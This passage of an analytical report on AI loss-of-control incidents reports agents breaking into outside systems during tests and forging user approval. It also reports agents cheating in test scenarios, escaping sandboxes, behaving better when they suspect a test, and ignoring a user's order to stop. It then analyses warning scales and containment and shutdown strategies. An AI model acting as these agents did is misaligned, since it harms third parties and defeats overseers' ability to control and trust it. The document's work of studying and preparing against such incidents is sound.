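| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
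| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The count was low in June and only returned to its late-winter level in July. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, but it was only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

Even a real doubling in reports would not show that agents had become less obedient, because the count depends on three things:

reported incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents that users post

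Some invented figures show how the count could double without agents behaving any worse:

| | June | July with more use | July with more publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 30 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share posted | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 150 | 300 | 300 |

In the middle column, agents misbehave a third less often per task than in June. In the last column, their behavior is unchanged, but more people post about it.

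Publicity could plausibly have affected the summer figures. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and 18 of the 30 days to 7 August fell on or after that date. If the daily counts were already rising before then, publicity cannot be the whole explanation.

Publicity is a weaker explanation for the rise over the winter. Incidents increased 4.9-fold between the first and last periods that Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared, while posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold. But the use of agents was also growing, and several new ones came out in those months. The researchers say that wider use, more capable models or changed reporting habits could each have contributed.

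Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which allows a rough correction for growth in their use. At that pace, capacity would have grown about 1.7-fold over the four winter months, so reported incidents per unit of capacity roughly tripled. Between the March peak and early August, capacity would have grown about 1.8-fold while reports rose 8%, so reported incidents per unit of capacity fell by about 40%. Capacity is a poor substitute for the number of tasks, and nobody knows what share of incidents people post. Still, the figures do not suggest that agents became steadily more disobedient through 2026.

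The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that a growing proportion of incidents involve more severe signs of deception, although most have caused no significant harm. In some recent cases, agents forged their users' approval by inserting fake messages into the conversation or by imitating the user's writing style. Forged approval is worrying even if it is rare, because approval is one of the main safeguards people rely on.

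The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the count. Many people never post about a problem, and employees often can't share transcripts from work. Databases that rely heavily on news reports record even fewer cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July. The Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone.

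Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal an unknown problem, but researchers also need to know how many people took the medicine to work out how common the problem is. For AI agents, developers hold most of the equivalent usage figures.

### What developers found in their own records

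After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had also contributed to the incidents by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

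Discovery was slow even though Anthropic already knew what to look for. It made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's and its last 41 days later.

Two other companies, Meta and Google, confirmed similar break-ins during tests. CNN reported Meta's in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. AISI's agents had also acted against real people in a test, so one laboratory's carelessness does not explain these incidents.

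The four incidents make up about one in 2.3 million of the transcripts that Anthropic's wider search flagged for signs of internet access. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no reason to attack anything. The rate must be far higher among cybersecurity tests with an accidental internet connection.

In September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later that month Michael Parekh (2026), citing Axios, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may prove trivial, and a company that searches harder will find more, but the total suggests that the published incidents are a small part of what developers have recorded.

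Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The late discoveries support this argument. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented these break-ins but would not help a company notice a new kind of failure.

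Developers also can't search records they don't have, such as those of open-weight models running on private computers. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that these publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang consider this experiment more worrying than the OpenAI incident.

### Rates from controlled tests

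Testers know how many times they ran each test, so they can calculate a rate. Gray Swan, a security startup, began publishing such rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measured how often agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. These were the three best results it reported and the two worst:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
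| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between Google's two models is larger than the gap between the best models of the three leading companies. A customer who knows only which company made an agent therefore knows little about how likely it is to cheat. Small differences in the table deserve less weight, because there were only 25 scenarios. A model could score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them.

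Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. The rate fell from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.3% with Opus 5.5, then barely changed with Mythos 5.2, at 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

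Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of its good behaviour may occur only in tests. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when given a hint that it was being tested. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved five times as often outside tests, its rate would be about 15%, still less than half of Mythos 5's. The factor of five comes from a different model and a different task, but the calculation suggests that suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

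A test rate can't be applied directly to real use because testers choose situations likely to prompt misbehavior. Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a month, and one task in 1,000 gives them a similar chance to use credentials they shouldn't. A model that did so in 39% of those cases would cause 39,000 incidents a month. At 3.1% it would cause 3,100, which is far fewer but still enough to occupy a large security team.

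Growth in use could also cancel the improvement. Going from 39% to 3.1% is nearly a 13-fold reduction, but if the number of tasks grew 4.6-fold a year and the rate stayed at 3.1%, the monthly total of incidents would return to 39,000 after about 20 months. By then, agents would probably have access to more valuable systems. Developers would have to keep lowering the rate to hold the number of incidents steady.

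### Which warning level fits?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated some of these incidents on its own warning scale on 6 August. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use. One was the AISI incident, in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a permitted test.

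Level 3 fits the record better now. By the end of September, four leading developers had reported that their models entered outside systems, which looks more like a consistent pattern than a few isolated incidents. Level 3 also covers cases that show two or more indicators together. An agent that forges its user's approval to do something forbidden shows both deception and unauthorised access.

The break-ins happened in tests, and level 3 requires a pattern "across deployments", so one could argue for level 2. It is unclear from the criteria whether a test counts as a deployment once the agent reaches a real company. It seems reasonable to count it, because the companies whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part.

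Level 4 has the loosest wording. One criterion is that systems actively undermine safety mechanisms. In a case from the Observatory, OpenAI's coding agent Codex recognised that it had permission only to read files, then gave itself more permissions and wrote one. Under a literal reading of the criterion, writing that single file would be enough for a "severe" warning. A sensible reader would want some minimum level of harm, but the criterion does not include one.

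Level 3's criterion of growing frequency is also hard to apply, because the scale doesn't adjust for growth in use. Oddities became more frequent over the winter by every measure above, but between March and early August only the raw count rose. IST could fix this by saying which measure it means and giving numbers for "isolated", "consistent" and "widespread".

### Little evidence about dependence

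All of these counts and rates describe what AI systems did. The Observatory's scoring covers scheming, harm and unexpected kinds of behaviour, but not how long the user needed to stop the agent or whether the user could have managed without it.

A few cases do include details about reversing the damage. An AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud division deleted and recreated a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent published malicious packages to a public software registry and kept going after its user told it to stop. The user couldn't remove the packages because the agent had caused a problem with the account's login security. A researcher could collect such details systematically by asking the people involved in each case how long recovery took and what was not recovered.

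Dependence would be harder to find this way, because people on X are more likely to work in technology than in a hospital or a government office, and organisations rarely post about their own staffing. The benefits office would have no alarming transcript to share. To learn how many offices are in its position, someone would have to ask them when they last did the work without the system.

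## How could lost control be regained, and at what cost?

An office that hasn't done its own work for years can regain control only slowly, by hiring and training people, but a company whose agents are attacking other people's computers may have only hours to regain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, tries to cover both situations. He proposes a two-stage response, with containment to stop an incident from getting worse and threat neutralisation to remove its cause. Recovery then repairs the damage, including any caused by containment.

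### Containment

Even a very capable AI system needs computers, networks and electricity, and to operate worldwide it would also need factories and robots. Containment cuts off some of these, so the system can no longer act freely, though it may survive. The right way to contain a system depends on whether it is resisting.

In an *accidental* loss of control, no AI system is trying to undermine people. For example, trading programs might react to one another faster than anyone can follow. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are set up beforehand to halt activity automatically when it crosses a limit. Stock exchanges pause trading after a steep fall in prices, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. Once a breaker separates the systems, the runaway process stops, and staff can investigate and restart. Knight Capital's $2 million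 account limit would have been a circuit breaker if the company had connected it to its trading system. The systems should also disconnect if the breaker itself stops working.

In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against people and may adapt to whatever they try. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, a method he takes from nuclear strategy. Officials would begin with limited measures and move to harsher ones with approval from higher up. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

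| Class of incident | Circuit breakers (accidental) | Escalating measures (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one facility at most | Automatic switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1: justifies significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response |
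| 2: justifies widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in many countries at once, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

A measure is justified only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measure would do. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for incidents in which humanity is about to lose its power to decide its own future. He generally advises against automatic breakers for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm would then cause a disaster.

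The framework's weak point is that somebody has to work out which kind of incident it is. The Hugging Face break-in could be read either way, because the agents coordinated and recognised that some of their actions were unauthorised, but they were looking for answers to a test. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework but acknowledges that telling the two kinds apart will matter a great deal in practice. When staff can't tell, they could reasonably use the automatic pause meant for accidents but restart the system only after the checks meant for adversaries. This would add some downtime after harmless accidents, which is usually a minor drawback for a system that one company can stop by itself.

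### Removing the threat before lifting the restrictions

Containment keeps an AI system from doing harm, but it doesn't necessarily remove the system or fix the weakness that let it escape. If officials lift the restrictions before that work is done, they restore the conditions in which the incident began.

In a small-scale case in July 2026, OpenAI resumed its tests before working out what its agents had been doing. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

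Some arithmetic shows how little time an incomplete clean-up can buy. Suppose a runaway program doubles its number of copies every day until containment stops it, and staff then delete 99% of the copies. If they lift the restrictions, the program will be back to its old numbers in less than a week:

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of copies left)

If the number of copies doubles every day, deleting 99% of them gains about 6.6 days before the program is back to its earlier numbers. Deleting 99.9% gains about 10 days, so a search that misses a tenth as many copies adds only a little over three days. Repairing the weakness that let the program spread could help much more, because it would lengthen the doubling time or stop the growth.

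An adversarial system could make this harder by hiding copies that start up again when the restrictions end, and it would have learned from its first failure. After an accident, removing the threat may only require disabling the channel through which the systems influenced each other. In both cases, Gruetzemacher recommends restarting the systems in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while staff check them. The surest remedy would be to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected computers and networks, but he doubts governments would accept the expense unless the damage was already enormous.

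Pressure to restart whatever the containment had shut off would grow every day that people went without it. Recovery can begin while a threat is still contained, but it will be slower and more painful. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by whether people can still change course afterwards. A government that restored electricity but kept its emergency powers indefinitely would fail this test.

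### Can a circuit breaker undo dependence?

Gruetzemacher classifies gradual dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control and calls its advanced form "slow capture". The framework's remedy is therefore circuit breakers. These are a poor fit for dependence, which grows over years, because they are meant for processes that move too fast or systems that affect each other too directly.

A breaker could stop the benefits office's eligibility system in a second, but the office would be just as dependent on the system when it came back on. A week's pause would help if staff needed a week to find a fault, but not if they needed two years to train their replacements.

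A breaker could do more good if it acted on the decisions that create dependence. For example, the office could decide in advance that if fewer than 90 people can assess claims by hand, managers may not automate more work or let another assessor go without replacing them. The rule wouldn't restore lost skills, but it would take effect while the shortage was still small. Regular drills would show the office what else it could no longer do.

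### Three last resorts

If an AI system had already spread around the world and threatened humanity, local measures might not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three options with global reach that the United States could, at least in theory, carry out quickly and alone.

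The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion in space to disable electronics on the ground. Its effect on AI is highly uncertain, because many buildings and devices have some protection. The harm to people is much easier to predict. The pulse could cripple power supplies and the economy, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. If the AI survived, people would have wrecked the equipment they needed to fight it. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive except perhaps in the most extreme circumstances.

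Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate. But the internet has so many separate routes and operators that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and a capable AI might find ways round a partial one. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would also lose connections they rely on. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

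The third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One kind would compete with it for computing power, and another would find and delete its copies. This would do less damage than the other options, and Vermeer thinks it more likely to work, although nobody has built such a tool. An AI with enough freedom to defeat the rogue might itself escape control, but strict limits might cause it to lose. The defending AI would have an important advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal computing power. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, because they can't cut off an AI's power or network access as quickly as a shutdown can.

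Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most because none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His assessment applies only to an AI that has already spread. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better whenever officials can identify the target. Officials should therefore act while they can still identify it.

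### An exercise with an unknown attacker

RAND has also tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which was run four times over two months from spring 2025. There were 50 players in all, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president.

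In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players had to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack when nobody knew who was responsible.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Fear of further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive action.

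They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are especially valuable because officials can take them before an investigation is finished.

In the second half, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals. When choosing new measures, players in every run wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do so selectively. They asked for a way to switch off particular systems, a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first, and backups for services such as food and health care. They also wanted a private channel to China, ideally one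 that already existed. In the two runs where players discussed public messages, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since some might be needed later.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers wrote the attack into the story. It is better evidence of what experienced people would find missing. It is also not fully independent of the other work, because Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication.

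In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps, including the lack of a clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on signs to look for, and share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. They say developers should write down whom to call at each stage of an incident, practise the procedure, and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. They also say governments should consider mandatory incident reports, protect employees who raise concerns, and strengthen security around model weights.

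Lawmakers have made some progress on reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. China has put AI security incidents on a national emergency list alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The reporting deadlines could help other organisations protect themselves, but agents can break into another company in less than three days, so the first response will nearly always have to come from whoever is running the system.

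### Lowering the cost beforehand

An AI system's operator can make a later shutdown less disruptive by limiting what the system can reach. Stix and colleagues propose looking at three features of each use: the *deployment context* (the task and its surroundings), *affordances* (the system's means of affecting the world), and *permissions* (what the system may do with those means).

For a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, a task called triage, the steps would look like this:

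1. **Deployment context.** The hospital decides whether the use is high-stakes, which triage clearly is. It then traces what else would go wrong if the system failed. If the urgency score also determines how many beds the hospital prepares, one error could affect several wards.
2. **Affordances.** Staff ask whether the system needs each connection, and what it could do with that connection in the worst case. It probably needs patients' records but not the internet.
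3. **Permissions.** Staff grant the least that the task requires. The system may read records but not change them, and it may suggest a priority but not send anyone home. Before removing a human check, the hospital compares the time saved with the added risk.

Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access. The hospital could guard against this by requiring someone who doesn't use the system every day to approve any new connection.

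These limits reduce the harm a system can do but not people's dependence on it. A triage system that can only read records and make suggestions could do almost no harm through cyberattacks, yet the emergency department may be unable to cope without it. The hospital therefore also needs other precautions.

One option is a staged release. Suppose a fault affects one patient in 2,000, and the hospital group first tries the system in a single department with 200 patients a day. Over 30 days, the fault has about a 95% chance of affecting at least one patient there, while the other departments work as before. The trial will reveal the fault only if nurses check the system's suggestions closely enough to recognise a bad one.

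A hospital can also use its contract to require data in a form that another supplier can use, notice before a model is withdrawn, and help switching suppliers. But if two suppliers build their products on the same underlying model, one shutdown order could disable both. A second supplier protects the hospital much better from a price rise or a bankruptcy than from a fault in a model they share.

The remaining fallback is people who can do the work without AI. Nurses who triage some patients without AI every month keep the skill at a modest cost, and their results can be compared with the AI's. A fallback also needs forms, a duty list, access to records, and a drill to find out which of these are missing.

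### What EU law requires

Some of these precautions will become legal duties in the European Union. Article 14 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to bring a system to "a halt in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

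The Act also requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system immediately, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to believe that the system doesn't comply with the law (Article 20). An organisation using a system must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions.

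None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026.

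The benefits office would probably fall under the 2027 date, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. A triage system is harder to place because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, which suggests the 2027 date, but medical devices belong to the group with the later date.

These duties would make it easier for someone to order a stop, but a hospital could meet them all and still have nobody to triage patients afterwards.

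### A hospital switches off its triage system

Suppose a hospital's emergency department receives ten patients an hour, and one nurse using an AI system can triage all of them. One morning, staff find that the system has been giving some heart patients too low a priority. They switch it off for 12 hours while the supplier investigates.

In a hospital without a rehearsed fallback, the nurse on duty is out of practice and can triage only four patients an hour by hand. Managers need two hours to find a second nurse, who is no faster. By then, 12 patients are waiting for triage, and even with both nurses working, the queue grows by two an hour.

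A hospital that has practised keeps a second nurse on call who arrives within half an hour. Both nurses can triage six patients an hour, because they do it regularly and the forms are ready.

| | No rehearsed fallback | Rehearsed fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Triage capacity once the second nurse arrives | 8 patients an hour | 12 patients an hour |
| Longest queue for triage | 32, and still growing after 12 hours | 2, gone after an hour and a half |
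| Longest wait for triage | About 4 hours | About 10 minutes |

A patient having a heart attack could be anywhere in that queue of 32. The figures are invented, and a real hospital would respond within those 12 hours by calling in more staff and sending ambulances to neighbouring hospitals, which would take on some of the burden. Patients also arrive in bursts, so even the prepared hospital would sometimes do worse than the table suggests. Both hospitals would need extra nurses to recheck everyone the system had already sorted that morning.

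The fallback also makes the hospital willing to act sooner. Putting a price on harm to patients is crude, but suppose that a shutdown costs $2 million without a fallback and $100,000 with one, and that leaving a faulty system on all day would cost $4 million. If managers weigh only these sums, the unprepared hospital will switch the system off once it is more than 50% sure that the fault is real, while the prepared hospital will do so above 2.5%. The prepared hospital can therefore act on the first nurse's suspicion, whereas the unprepared one has a reason to wait for more evidence while the system goes on misjudging patients.

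### Who pays for readiness?

The hospital would normally pay for its own drills and on-call staff, and recover the cost from patients, insurers or taxpayers. The AI supplier pays only if the contract says so. If readiness costs $150,000 a year and saves $1.9 million in each shutdown, it is worth paying for when the chance of a shutdown is above about 8% a year.

At a 10% annual chance of a shutdown, the fallback saves an average of $190,000 a year and is a good investment for society. But if patients and neighbouring hospitals bear half the cost of a bad shutdown, the hospital itself saves only $95,000 a year, less than it spends. Competition adds to the problem, because there is a 59% chance that no shutdown will happen in five years, which would leave a rival that never prepared $750,000 better off. The rival could use the money to lower its prices or buy more equipment, and its managers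 would look more efficient.

Brian Jackson (2026) argues in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that readiness can be a competitive advantage. Companies and countries that adopt AI first will also suffer its accidents, so a slower competitor that handles accidents better may gain more in the long run. He measures success by the benefits that remain after subtracting the losses when things go wrong.

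This argument is right but limited. It will persuade an organisation that bears the losses from its own accidents and has them often enough to notice. It is less persuasive where other people bear the losses, or where accidents are so rare that an unprepared company may be sold or its managers promoted before one happens. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, so most have not yet acted on whatever advantage readiness may bring.

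Governments would have to pay for most of the measures needed to regain control at a national scale. Gruetzemacher wants backup supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders facing an adversarial AI would be less afraid to order a shutdown. He also wants safeguards that software alone can't defeat, such as physical switches for power stations. He considers these measures more politically realistic than slowing AI development, and much of the preparation would be useful in any disaster. But he reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage the work on safeguards.

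Hospitals are an easier place to start, because regulators already inspect them. A regulator could require every hospital that relies on AI triage to pass a yearly drill without it. Each hospital would still have to pay its $150,000, but doing so wouldn't put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.
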